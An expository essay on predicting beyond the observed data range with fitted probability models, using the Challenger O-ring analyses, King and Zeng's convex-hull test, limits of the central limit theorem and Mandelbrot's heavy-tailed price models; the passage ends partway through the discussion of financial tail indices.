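# Predicting unobserved conditions from a fitted probability model

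## What predicting outside the observed range involves

Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of the data. An engineer who has observed how a rubber seal performs between 53°F and 81°F must extrapolate to predict how it will behave at 31°F. A hydrologist with fifty years of river levels must also extrapolate to estimate how high a wall would keep out the worst flood in a thousand years. Both will usually choose a general mathematical form for a probability model, fit it to the observations, and use it to compute an answer for the unobserved case. They can compute an answer for any case, however remote, but it may not be reliable.

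People disagree about how to predict outside the observed range. Some extend a simple model, often the normal distribution, as long as there is no evidence against it. Others start from distributions that give extreme values more probability, or use extreme value theory, a branch of probability that derives the shape of the far tail from fairly general conditions. Some widen the model to cover more of their uncertainty. Others argue that a curve fitted to past data cannot justify any prediction about new conditions unless one knows which parts of the underlying process stay fixed.

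### Models, parameters and tails

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. A probability model is a family of distributions that share a form but differ in one or more numbers, called the distribution parameters. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has two parameters. The mean sets its centre, and the variance sets its spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the spread in the units of the data.

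Fitting a model means estimating its parameters from data. The most common method, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose 9 out of 138 seals are found damaged, and every seal has the same chance *p* of damage, independently of the others. The probability of this result is proportional to $p^9(1-p)^{129}$, which is largest at *p* = 9/138, or about 6.5%.

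Seals probably don't all have the same chance, though, and cold may affect it. If it does, temperature is an operating condition, meaning a circumstance that can vary and that affects the outcome. A model with an operating condition has a separate distribution for each value of that condition, and the parameters determine how the distribution changes with it.

The tail of a distribution holds its rare, extreme values. Statisticians call a tail heavy when its probabilities fall more slowly than any exponential function. The standard example is a power law, where the probability of exceeding *x* falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If outcomes exceed some level, measured from the centre of the distribution, one time in a thousand, a normal distribution puts the chance of exceeding twice that level at about one in 3 billion. The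 chance is one in a million with an exponential tail and one in 4,000 with a power law of index 2. Models that give the same probability for the thousand-to-one event can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred thousand for an event twice as large.

### Three ways of leaving the observed range

The hydrologist wants to predict a rarer event from the same distribution. The river and the weather patterns are the same, but fifty years is too short a period to expect a thousand-year flood. The difficulty is entirely in the tail of the distribution, where there is little or no data.

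The engineer with the seals has to predict damage at a new operating condition, 31°F, from observations made at 53°F and above. The engineer must therefore assume that the relation between temperature and damage continues below 53°F. Damage might be quite common at 31°F, but predicting it would still require this assumption.

A prediction can also fail because the parameters, or the mechanism that produces the data, have changed. For example, someone may build a dam upstream or redesign the joint that the seal sits in. The old record then describes a regime that has ended, where a regime is a set of conditions under which one relation holds with one set of parameter values. Forecasts of ordinary conditions, such as next spring's average river level, go wrong too. In *What's successful extrapolation*, the philosopher of science Khosrowi similarly distinguishes extending a trend beyond the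 data from carrying a claim from one domain into another.

There is no sharp boundary between these cases, and the data often don't show which one applies. If a single relation between cold and damage holds down to 31°F, that temperature is just a new value of the same variable. If the rubber stiffens abruptly somewhere around 40°F, a launch at 31°F belongs to a new regime, and the warm launches provide little information about it. The launch record, which starts at 53°F, would look the same in both cases.

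### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to failed seals in a joint of the right solid rocket booster. Each shuttle flew with six of these "field joints", three per booster. Each joint had a primary rubber O-ring to hold back the hot gas and a secondary O-ring behind it.

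The night before the launch, engineers and managers from NASA and from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spent three hours on a conference call about the morning's forecast of 31°F. They had a chart of past O-ring damage against temperature. According to a later statistical analysis that Cherry quotes in *Challenger*, the points formed a U shape, with damage at both the cold and the warm end. The group concluded that the record held no evidence of a temperature effect. Some participants still wanted to wait for 53°F, because they had physical reasons to think that cold was bad for the rings. But the chart showed only the flights with damage. Once the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the undamaged flights, the pattern was plain, with damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the many warmer ones.

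That was a mistake about the data in hand, and a better chart would have fixed it. A harder problem remains after the correction. Twenty-three earlier flights had left usable records, at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F, and none of them was anywhere near 31°F. (The air turned out to be at 36°F at launch, according to extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), still 15 degrees colder than at any launch before.)

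The usual model for such data is logistic regression. A straight line won't do for a probability, since it runs below 0 and above 1, so the model puts the straight line on the logarithm of the odds. With *p* for the chance of damage to a ring and *t* for temperature in °F, Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 5.085 - 0.1156\,t$$

to the 138 primary rings of the 23 flights, 9 of them damaged. Each extra degree multiplies the odds of damage by $e^{-0.1156}$, or about 0.89. The fitted chance per ring is 1.4% at 81°F and 26% at 53°F. Put in 31 for *t* and the result is 82%, or about five rings out of six. Three standard tests found no lack of fit, though Simonoff warns that with so few rings per flight none of the three is very trustworthy.

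The 82% estimate at 31°F is less stable than the estimates inside the observed range. One flight, at 75°F, differed from the other damaged flights because hot gas had blown past two rings without eroding them. When Simonoff left that flight out, the estimate at 53°F rose from 26% to 33%, while the estimate at 31°F rose from 82% to 96%. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, a worked example from the University of Toronto, fits the same logistic form to another published version of the data, which seems to count damage slightly differently, and estimates 99% at 31°F.

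Damage to a primary ring doesn't always lead to disaster, because the secondary ring may hold. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, whose 1989 paper is the standard statistical treatment of the case, therefore also estimated the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, against about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 60°F estimate is better supported because earlier flights had launched at temperatures both above and below it, while the 31°F estimate depends on extending the fitted curve below the temperature of any earlier flight.

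To examine how much the prediction depends on the choice of curve, Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, reanalysed the flights with six models. Three use temperature alone and differ in the link function, the S-shaped curve that converts a straight line into a probability. One adds the pressure at which technicians had tested the joints for leaks, one adds a squared temperature term, and one has no temperature effect, as some people involved in the launch decision believed. Draper gave the six models equal initial probabilities, then updated those probabilities using the flight data.

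| Model | Mean chance of primary-ring erosion at 31°F | Probability of the model after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log link, temperature | 0.97 | 28% |
| Logistic link, temperature | 0.90 | 29% |
| Probit link, temperature | 0.85 | 30% |
| Logistic, temperature and leak-test pressure | 0.88 | 6% |
| Logistic, temperature and its square | 0.54 | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.5% |

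Draper counts erosion only, which is probably why the plain logistic model gives a figure closer to Simonoff's 96% than to the 82%. The curves of the first five models nearly coincide over the temperatures of the actual flights, but at 31°F their means range from 0.54 to 0.97. That range understates the disagreement, because the squared-temperature model, which gives the 0.54, leaves the probability almost undetermined. Its distribution is concentrated near 0 and near 1, with little in between.

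Draper averaged over all six, following a general proposal about structural uncertainty (uncertainty about a model's form rather than its parameter values), and got a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.33 to 1. The single logistic model of Dalal and his colleagues had given almost the same mean, with an interval from 0.5 to 1. Their estimate contained about as much information as observing three rings at 31°F would provide, and Draper's about as much as observing one.

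None of this justifies the launch, because every model that the flight data did not rule out gives a mean chance of erosion above one half. Draper also reports an analysis by Michael Lavine that assumes only that rings fail independently and that cold never lowers the chance of damage. It puts the chance between 0.33 and 1. The lower bound is the share of rings damaged at 53°F, two out of six, applied to 31°F. Very weak assumptions were therefore enough to justify waiting, but not to give a precise probability. The flights support the assumption about cold, but Draper also bases it on engineering judgement about rubber, and at 31°F it has to rest mostly on that judgement.

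### Why a good fit cannot choose the curve

It is tempting to think that a more careful statistician would have found the right curve among the five. The likelihood shows why not. Write $t_i$ for the temperature of flight *i* and $y_i$ for the number of its six primary rings that were damaged. Up to a constant, the probability of the whole record under a curve *p* is

$$L(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{23} p(t_i)^{\,y_i}\,\bigl[1-p(t_i)\bigr]^{6-y_i}$$

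This expression depends on the curve only through its values at the 16 distinct temperatures of the 23 flights. The lowest of these is 53°F, so changing the curve below that temperature does not change *L*. For example, a curve that follows the logistic curve down to 53°F and then drops to 5% at 31°F would fit the data equally well.

Other checks have the same limitation. Goodness-of-fit tests compare the curve only with the observed flights. Cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the data and scores it on the rest, scores it only on more warm flights. A rule that favours simpler models will pick one, but that preference comes from the analyst, and no launch above 53°F can show that it holds at 31°F.

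(The flights were still useful! They all but eliminated the model with no temperature effect. They could do that because a flat line already fits badly between 53°F and 81°F. What they couldn't do is separate models that disagree only somewhere else.)

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of the problem that involves no numbers. He defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before some future time *T* and is green, or is not examined before *T* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first emerald dug up after *T* would be green under the first generalisation and blue under the second.

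Whether "grue" or "green" looks simpler depends on the language one starts from, so "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. Goodman showed this by adding a second predicate, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *T* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before *T*, and otherwise bleen", and then the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a time. Goodman concluded that some predicates are projectible, meaning that observed instances support a generalisation to unobserved ones, and that others aren't. Neither logical form nor the observations determine which predicates are projectible.

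The redrawn O-ring curve, logistic down to 53°F and a different shape below that, is a grue-like hypothesis with a temperature in place of the date. Most people would rightly dismiss an arbitrary kink as contrived. But Goodman's riddle is harder to dismiss in practice because some rival hypotheses are plausible. The probit and complementary log-log curves in Draper's table are textbook models, and it is reasonable to think that rubber might behave differently near freezing.

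### How far is too far

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) examine how far a model can extrapolate before its predictions become unreliable. They note that with ordinary American data, one can sensibly ask how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same fitted model will also produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points. The confidence interval around the second estimate will be wider, but it is still computed on the assumption that the model is right, and there is little reason to assume that at 200 points.

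Their proof makes the worry precise. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two models that each give an expected outcome for any set of conditions *x*, and define model dependence at *x* as the distance between their answers, $\lVert g_1(x)-g_2(x)\rVert$. They assume that the models agree, near enough, at some central point $X^*$ where data are plentiful. They also assume that neither model changes infinitely fast: between any two points, the change in $g_1$ is at most a constant $L_1$ times the distance between them, and likewise for $g_2$ with $L_2$ (mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition). To get from one model's answer at *x* to the other's, one can go back along the first model to $X^*$, step across to the second, and come out again along it to *x*. The direct gap can't exceed the sum of those three legs, and the middle one is about zero, so

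$$\lVert g_1(x)-g_2(x)\rVert \;\lesssim\; (L_1+L_2)\,\lVert x-X^*\rVert$$

The result limits how far two models can disagree, and this limit rises in proportion to the distance from the data. The models may still agree far from the data. The data can't supply the slope limits $L_1$ and $L_2$ for a region without observations. Simonoff's curve is never steeper than about 3 percentage points per degree. For two curves with that slope limit, the maximum possible disagreement reaches 100 points about 17 degrees from the centre of the data, at around 53°F. At 31°F, the two curves could therefore disagree by any amount.

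King and Zeng test whether a question requires extrapolation by using the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains all the data points. With one variable, the hull is the interval from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two, it is the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around the points on a graph. Questions about points inside the hull require interpolation, and questions about points outside it require extrapolation. This test can identify cases that checking each variable separately would miss, because a point may lie within the observed range of every variable and still be a combination unlike anything in the data. Computing the hull is too slow to be practical when there are many variables, so King and Zeng check whether a point is inside it without computing it. A point is inside exactly when it is a weighted average of the data points with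 no negative weights, and linear programming can determine in seconds whether such weights exist.

They tested this on a popular question in their field, the effect of democracy, using a respected data set on state failure. Poland becoming autocratic in 1990 and Hungary becoming a full democracy in 1989 both fall inside the hull, because history contains enough similar countries. An autocratic Canada in 1996 and a fully democratic Saudi Arabia fall outside it. They then switched every full democracy to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy, 5,814 country-years in all. Only 28.4% of the switched cases fell inside the hull, and estimates for the other 71.6% would depend heavily on the choice of model. Yet researchers in this field routinely estimate such effects from the full data.

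A point inside the hull can still be far from any data, since the data may cluster around the edges and leave a hole in the middle. King and Zeng therefore also measure the distance between points. They divide the gap between two points on each variable by that variable's observed range, then average the results across all variables. By that measure, the planned Challenger launch was 22/28, or 79% of the observed range, away from even the nearest earlier flight.

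Sambanis and Michaelides, in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, which first appeared in 2008, objected that the hull test is too severe. They define extrapolation as going outside the support of the *population*, the set of all values that the conditions could take, rather than outside the observed sample. King and Zeng had themselves noted a version of this definition, from the economist Charles Manski. In Sambanis and Michaelides's simulations, all the data came from one common population, yet the hull test classed more cases as extrapolation as the sample shrank or the number of variables grew. Their complaint has some intuitive force, since a small sample seems a poor reason to call a question illegitimate.

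In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng replied that this is how a test of evidence should work. When they reran the simulation, the distance from each data point to its nearest match in the comparison group grew under the same conditions that pushed cases out of the hull. They also pointed out that, under the population definition, whether a prediction counts as extrapolation depends on the distribution the analyst assumes. Suppose the observed values of a variable are 0, 1 and 3. If the analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, whose support is every whole number from zero up, a prediction at 200 doesn't count as extrapolation. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, whose support is the entire number line, no prediction does. They conceded that the population definition can be reasonable for someone who is sure of the population,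 the form of the model, and the model's stability at the new point, though almost nobody with observational data is sure of all three.

King and Zeng have the stronger argument, at least for anyone who wants to know how much of an answer comes from evidence. The population definition assumes much of what is in doubt. It also would not count predicting a thousand-year flood as extrapolation, because a flood of that size lies within the support of any sensible distribution of river levels, even though fifty years of records contain nothing close to it.

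Neither definition accounts for a change of mechanism. If NASA had redesigned the joint and flown it at 70°F, that launch would have been in the middle of the hull and well inside the population of launch temperatures, and earlier flights had already launched at 70°F. But the data from all 23 flights would have come from the old design.

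## The case for extending a normal or other simple model

Observed data can't show which curve is right outside their range, so anyone who extrapolates needs another reason to prefer one. There is an unusually good reason to prefer the normal distribution, because mathematicians can derive its shape from how an outcome arises, without any data from the tail.

### Sums of many small effects

Suppose $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and a finite variance σ². According to the central limit theorem, as *n* grows, the distribution of

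$$\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n-n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt n}$$

approaches the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The shape of the original distribution makes almost no difference to the end result. The philosopher Lyon, in *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?*, adds up four draws from a flat distribution between −1 and 1, and the total already follows a bell curve closely.

This happens because independent effects partly cancel. The spread of the sum grows only as √*n*, and the peculiarities of the original shape shrink relative to that spread. For example, skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, falls as 1/√*n*. In the limit, the shape of the original distribution no longer matters beyond its mean and variance.

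The physicist Jaynes, in *The central, Gaussian or normal distribution*, a chapter of his book *Probability Theory* (2003), retells a derivation that builds the curve one effect at a time. In 1941 an electrical engineer, Vernon Landon, was studying noise in communication circuits. Noise from vacuum tubes, neon signs and resistors differed in strength, but no test then known could tell the sources apart. Landon asked which distribution keeps its form, apart from a larger variance, when a small independent voltage joins the noise already there. Write $p(v)$ for the density of the noise voltage *v*, and give the small addition mean 0 and variance $\epsilon^2$. To leading order the addition changes *p* by $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,\partial^2p/\partial v^2$. If only the variance has changed, the change must also equal $\epsilon^2\,\partial p/\partial\sigma^2$. Hence

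$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \sigma^2}=\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial v^2}$$

This is the diffusion equation, and its solution, starting from no noise at all, is the normal distribution.

If an outcome really does arise like this, a normal model fitted to observed cases should also describe unobserved ones, because the same process produces both. But it is hard to know when an outcome does arise like this. Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) gives as examples people's heights, guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar, and the water that each rainfall leaves in a cup. Rain is a doubtful example, since the amount of water can't fall below zero but can be very large. Lyon argues that scientists often cite the theorem without checking its conditions. In his example of a batch of loaves that should each weigh 1,000 grams, the errors in flour,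 water and salt don't share one distribution, so the simple theorem doesn't apply. A more general version, due to Lindeberg and Feller, allows different distributions but requires each variance to be small compared with the total. That condition fails if the baker judges the flour by eye and weighs everything else precisely. A loaf also has only about half a dozen sizeable sources of error.

The central limit theorem also requires the effects to add. When many small effects multiply instead, the theorem applies to the logarithm of the outcome, so the outcome is log-normal. Lyon points out that a log-normal distribution looks very like a normal one if its spread is small relative to its mean, and that human height may be an example. But the two differ greatly far into the tail. For a quantity with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 100, the chance of exceeding 1,200 is 2.3% under a normal model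 and 3.0% under a log-normal one, and it would take a fairly large sample to detect the difference. The chance of exceeding 1,500 is about one in 3.5 million under the normal model and one in 52,000 under the log-normal.

### Assuming only a mean and a variance

Jaynes thought that much of this worry was misplaced. He recalled the probabilist Willy Feller denouncing normal error distributions because real errors almost never follow them. Jaynes replied that scientists almost never know the true frequencies of their errors and usually know only the errors' general size. He argued that they should therefore choose the distribution that expresses this knowledge and assumes nothing more.

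He measured what a distribution adds by its entropy, $H(p)=-\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the normal has the largest entropy. The proof is short. Let φ be the normal density with mean μ and variance σ², so that

$$-\log\varphi(x)=\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The average of this expression is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ under any density *p* with that mean and variance, because *x* enters only through the squared deviation. Gibbs' inequality states that $-\int p\log p\le-\int p\log\varphi$, so no such *p* has an entropy above $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is the entropy of φ. Knill (2026) uses the same inequality to connect this result with the central limit theorem. Adding an independent copy of a variable to it and rescaling the sum to the original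 variance raises the entropy, and repeating this step leads to the normal distribution.

Jaynes also offered an explanation of why the normal model works so well in practice. Under that model, the estimate of a quantity measured *n* times is the average of the measurements. The error of this estimate is exactly the average of the *n* actual errors, whatever distribution they came from. If the errors are independent with equal variance, no other weighted average has a smaller expected squared error.

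The maximum-entropy argument for the normal distribution is strong for estimating a centre, but it doesn't carry over to a tail. Entropy is an average over the whole distribution, and the region more than 6 standard deviations from the mean contributes less than a ten-millionth of the normal distribution's total. The maximum-entropy criterion therefore depends very little on the probabilities in that region. Yet the normal distribution gives the region a specific probability, about 2 in a billion. If only the mean and variance are known, Chebyshev's inequality shows only that the probability is at most 1/36. Jaynes's method can use further knowledge, such as a fourth moment or an upper bound, but analysts usually lack that knowledge for rare events.

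Jaynes also said that the argument doesn't justify extrapolation by itself. A scientist's knowledge of past noise never includes the noise in the next measurement, so applying that knowledge to the next measurement is an inductive inference, which may or may not be justified. He wanted to carry forward only the features of past noise, such as its mean square, that one expects to persist.

### Fewer parameters

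The argument for simple forms also applies to straight lines and other models with few parameters. Every sample contains some noise, and a flexible model fits part of it. Portland State University's *Predictive Accuracy*, a set of course notes, defines a model's variance as how much the fitted model changes from one sample to another. When a curve with *k* parameters is fitted to *n* observations by least squares (which minimises the sum of squared errors), the variance of the fitted values averages $k\sigma^2/n$ over the data points, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A fifth-degree polynomial has six parameters and a line has two, so the polynomial's fitted values have three times the average variance. Outside the range of the data the ratio is much larger, because the highest power of *x* dominates.

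A simple model can predict well even when the world isn't simple. With limited data, a line can predict better than a curve of the correct form, because estimating the curve's four extra parameters may add more error than leaving them out.

The global temperature record is a good test because enough time has passed to check the predictions. Rust (2001), in *Fitting Nature's Basic Functions I. Polynomials and Linear Least Squares*, fitted polynomials to the yearly averages from 1856 to 1999, measured as differences from the 1961–1990 average. A fifth-degree polynomial followed the record visibly better than a line did, and all six of its coefficients were statistically significant. It predicted 3.19°C for 2021. Rust warned against taking that number seriously, and it is sensitive to rounding in the coefficients. At 2021 the polynomial's positive terms add up to about 249 degrees and its negative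 terms cancel almost all of that, so using the coefficients as printed, to two or three digits, changes the prediction to about 2.3°C.

Rust's straight line gives 0.24°C for 2021. The actual figure was about 0.8°C, so the line was off by roughly half a degree and the polynomial by more than two.

Parsimony is less useful for choosing between equally simple forms. For the O-rings, it gives no reason to prefer the logistic, probit or complementary log-log curve, since each has two parameters. Knowing the form of the relationship helps more. According to the University of Waterloo's *Extrapolation*, a least-squares curve has a much smaller error outside the data than a polynomial forced through every point, but this advice is for when one already knows that the data are, say, linear or exponential.

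### The error bars of a fitted line

A defender of simple models doesn't have to pretend that a remote prediction is as certain as a near one. When a straight line is fitted to *n* points $(x_i,y_i)$ with independent errors of variance σ², the variance of the error in predicting a new outcome at $x_0$ is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac1n+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}\right),\qquad S_{xx}=\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

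The 1 is for the noise in the new outcome, which more data cannot remove. The 1/*n* is for uncertainty about the height of the line at the average condition $\bar x$. The last term is for uncertainty about the slope. An error in the slope shifts the prediction in proportion to the distance from $\bar x$, so the variance it adds grows with the square of that distance.

All three terms assume that the line is right. Let $m(x_0)$ be the true average outcome at $x_0$, and let $\ell(x_0)$ be the value that the fitted line would give on average over repeated samples. The expected squared error of the prediction is then the variance above plus

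$$\bigl[m(x_0)-\ell(x_0)\bigr]^2$$

This extra term can be arbitrarily large far from the data, where no observations limit it. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, another set of course notes, therefore restricts the formula to conditions within the scope of the model. It also requires a linear relation and normal errors.

Rust's temperature line shows how little the interval can widen. His published uncertainties imply a σ of about 0.14°C. For 2021, 22 years past the end of the data, the formula gives a 95% interval from −0.04°C to 0.52°C. That interval is less than 2% wider than the one for 1927, in the middle of the record, and the actual 0.8°C lies well outside it. Even for 2426, the standard error would be only 1.4 times as large as in the middle. This line was arguably already failing inside the observed range, since Rust had noticed slow waves in the differences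 between the line and the data. But curves that pass their tests inside the range can also disagree outside it, as the O-ring curves did at 31°F.

### Where the central limit theorem stops

The central limit theorem limits the difference between a sum's true probabilities and those from a normal model, but not their ratio. With 1,000 terms, the difference may be as large as a few percentage points. If the normal model gives one in a billion and the true probability is one in 30,000, the difference is tiny and consistent with the theorem. So although the theorem makes a normal model seem safer than a fitted line, it doesn't rule out large relative errors in small probabilities.

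How far out the ratio stays close to 1 depends on the tails of the individual terms. Suppose that the terms have mean 0, variance 1 and a power-law tail with index α above 2. Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, set out the classic result of the mathematician S. V. Nagaev. Under a mild further condition on the moments, and for large *n*, the chance that the sum exceeds its mean by more than *t* standard deviations (with *t* at least 1) is approximately

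$$P(S_n>t\sqrt n)\;\approx\;\bar\Phi(t)+n\,\bar F(t\sqrt n)$$

Here $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the normal tail probability, and $\bar F(x)$ is the chance that one term exceeds *x*. The sum can become very large because many terms are each a little above average, which gives the normal part, or because a single term exceeds the whole amount. Any of the *n* terms could be that one.

The normal part falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. The other part falls only as a power of *t*, and its size is roughly $n\cdot(\sqrt n)^{-\alpha}=n^{1-\alpha/2}$. Setting the two equal gives the changeover:

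$$t\approx\sqrt{(\alpha-2)\ln n}$$

With *n* = 1,000 and α = 3, the normal approximation holds out to about 2.6 standard deviations. A million terms would extend that range only to 3.7. Beyond the range, a single large term dominates the sum, and the approximation is off by a factor that keeps growing with distance from the mean.

The square-root formula gives the leading behaviour for large *n*. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023) gives the corrections, which depend on the distribution and can move the changeover noticeably at *n* = 1,000. For example, Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped with tail index 3. For a sum of 1,000 draws from it, the two parts of Nagaev's formula are as follows.

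| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal part | Part from one large term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 19,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 32,000 |

The parts are equal at about 3.6 standard deviations here. A record of 200 such sums would probably include none that far out. A normal curve would fit that record well but would be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands at 6 standard deviations.

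The normal approximation can also fail for terms with light tails, whose probabilities fall at least exponentially. According to Mikosch and Yslas, the ratio for these terms is sure to approach 1 only while *t* is small compared with $n^{1/6}$, which is about 3 for 1,000 terms. Further out, the skewness of the terms begins to matter. For power laws with α below 2, the variance is infinite and the normal approximation never applies. As Berger and colleagues explain, one large term then accounts for every unusually large deviation. Changes in market prices appear to have heavy tails, which is one reason the dispute over normal models has been so lively in finance.

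### Where the normal model remains sound

A defender can accept all of this and still justify using the normal model in many cases. Two standard deviations from the mean, the heavy-tailed sum in the table differs from the normal model by only about 4%. Most practical questions, such as how much a typical batch will vary or how precise an average is, concern outcomes in that range. Replacing the normal model there would add parameters and improve predictions little.

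The defender can also extrapolate a long way if a theory covers the new case. Electrical noise in a resistor is again the best example. Jaynes cites Nyquist's law, which gives the mean square noise voltage across a resistance *R*, in a frequency band of width Δ*f*, as $4kTR\,\Delta f$, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. An engineer who has measured a resistor only at room temperature can use this to predict the noise in a cold laboratory. The law gives the new variance, and the distribution is still normal because the noise is the sum of a huge number of small independent contributions. If there were $10^{18}$ light-tailed contributions, $n^{1/6}$ would be 1,000, so the changeover would be far beyond any voltage that matters.

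An engineer can also tell from the theory where Nyquist's law stops applying. The law is the low-frequency limit of Planck's radiation law, so it fails at very high frequencies. It covers only thermal noise, and Jaynes warns that a defective apparatus can be far noisier than the law predicts.

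## The case for non-normal models

An engineer has a theory of why the noise in a resistor is normal. Most data come without one, and then a lot depends on whether the analyst picks the normal distribution or something with heavier tails. Take the normal distribution and Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and rescale the *t* so that both have mean 0 and variance 1. The chance that the rescaled *t* exceeds *x* is

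$$P(X>x)=\frac12-\frac1\pi\left(\arctan x+\frac{x}{1+x^2}\right)$$

which falls roughly as $x^{-3}$ when *x* is large. The normal distribution puts 2.3% of its probability above 2 standard deviations and the *t* puts 2.0% there, so a few hundred observations of how often the data pass that level would hardly separate them. Above 5 standard deviations the chances are about 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 620. The forecasts now differ more than 5,000-fold. QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, an online economics lecture, draws a million values from the normal distribution and gets none beyond 5 standard deviations in either direction. A million draws from the *t* would include about 3,200.

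The two curves differ near the centre. The *t* has 82% of its probability within 1 standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for the normal, and a hundred observations would usually reveal that gap if the standard deviation were known. This would be evidence against the normal distribution, but it wouldn't show how to extend the curve beyond the data, because many distributions with a tall centre have light tails.

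### Cotton prices and stable distributions

The longest argument over whether normal models are adequate has been about market prices. In 1900 the mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed that successive price changes are independent and normally distributed, with a variance proportional to the length of the interval. The central limit theorem seemed to support him, because a day's change is the sum of the changes from many transactions.

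Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, objected that price records contain far too many large changes for a normal distribution. He measured changes in the logarithm of the price, which are nearly the same as percentage changes when they are small. For cotton, the variance of the daily changes did not converge as he added more data. Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, reports that it still varied erratically after 1,300 observations.

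Mandelbrot concluded that the true variance was infinite. He wanted to keep one convenient property of Bachelier's model, which is that adding independent normal variables gives another normal variable. Distributions with this property are called stable. For a variable *U* centred on zero, let *U*′ and *U*″ be independent copies of it. Then *U* is stable if, for any positive numbers *s*′ and *s*″, the sum $s'U'+s''U''$ has the same distribution as $sU$ for some *s*. The scales combine by the rule

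$$s^\alpha=(s')^\alpha+(s'')^\alpha,\qquad 0<\alpha\le 2$$

When α = 2, this reduces to adding variances, and the distribution is normal. If α is below 2, the distribution has a power-law tail of index α and an infinite variance, though its mean is still finite if α is above 1.

Besides being convenient, stable distributions have theoretical support from a generalisation of the central limit theorem. If one adds up independent draws from a single distribution, then shifts and rescales the sum, any limit other than a constant must be stable. The limit is normal when the draws have a finite variance, and can be a stable distribution with α below 2 when they don't. Bachelier's reasoning about many small transactions therefore supports the whole stable family, and α has to be determined in some other way.

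The theory predicted that the spread of price changes over *T* days would grow as $T^{1/\alpha}$ and that their distribution would keep its shape. On a plot of the logarithm of the chance of exceeding *u* against the logarithm of *u*, the tail should approach a straight line of slope −α, and the monthly curve should be the daily curve shifted sideways. Mandelbrot checked these predictions by plotting daily changes for 1900–05 and 1944–58 and monthly changes for 1880–1940. The curves were close to parallel, and a stable distribution with α = 1.7 matched them well. With that value, price changes over 20 trading days spread 5.8 times as widely as daily changes, compared with 4.5 times in Bachelier's model. The sideways shift between the daily and monthly curves implied about 18 trading days in a month, somewhat fewer than the real number, which suggested that successive changes weren't quite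 independent.

Infinite variance would undermine a lot of ordinary statistics. The variance computed from *n* draws grows roughly as $n^{2/\alpha-1}$, so with α = 1.7, ten times as much data typically gives a variance 1.5 times as large. Least squares would lose its usual justification. Fama adds that stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level, may not work as intended. If price changes follow a stable distribution with α below 2, most of a large fall usually happens in a few big jumps, and the price may skip the set level altogether. Fama also tested the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. All had longer tails than a normal distribution, and his estimates of α were consistently below 2.

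This was good evidence against the normal model, but there was still no theory to explain the extrapolation. Mandelbrot wrote that he had "not the slightest idea" why large price movements should be a simple extrapolation of ordinary ones.

### A tail index near 3

Evidence soon emerged against the stable model's central prediction, that the distribution keeps its shape over longer intervals. In 1972 Officer examined securities over several intervals and found that the shape changed. Mandelbrot (2001), in *Scaling in financial prices*, accepts this finding and acknowledges that Fama had seen some tails with an index above 2, which no stable distribution has.

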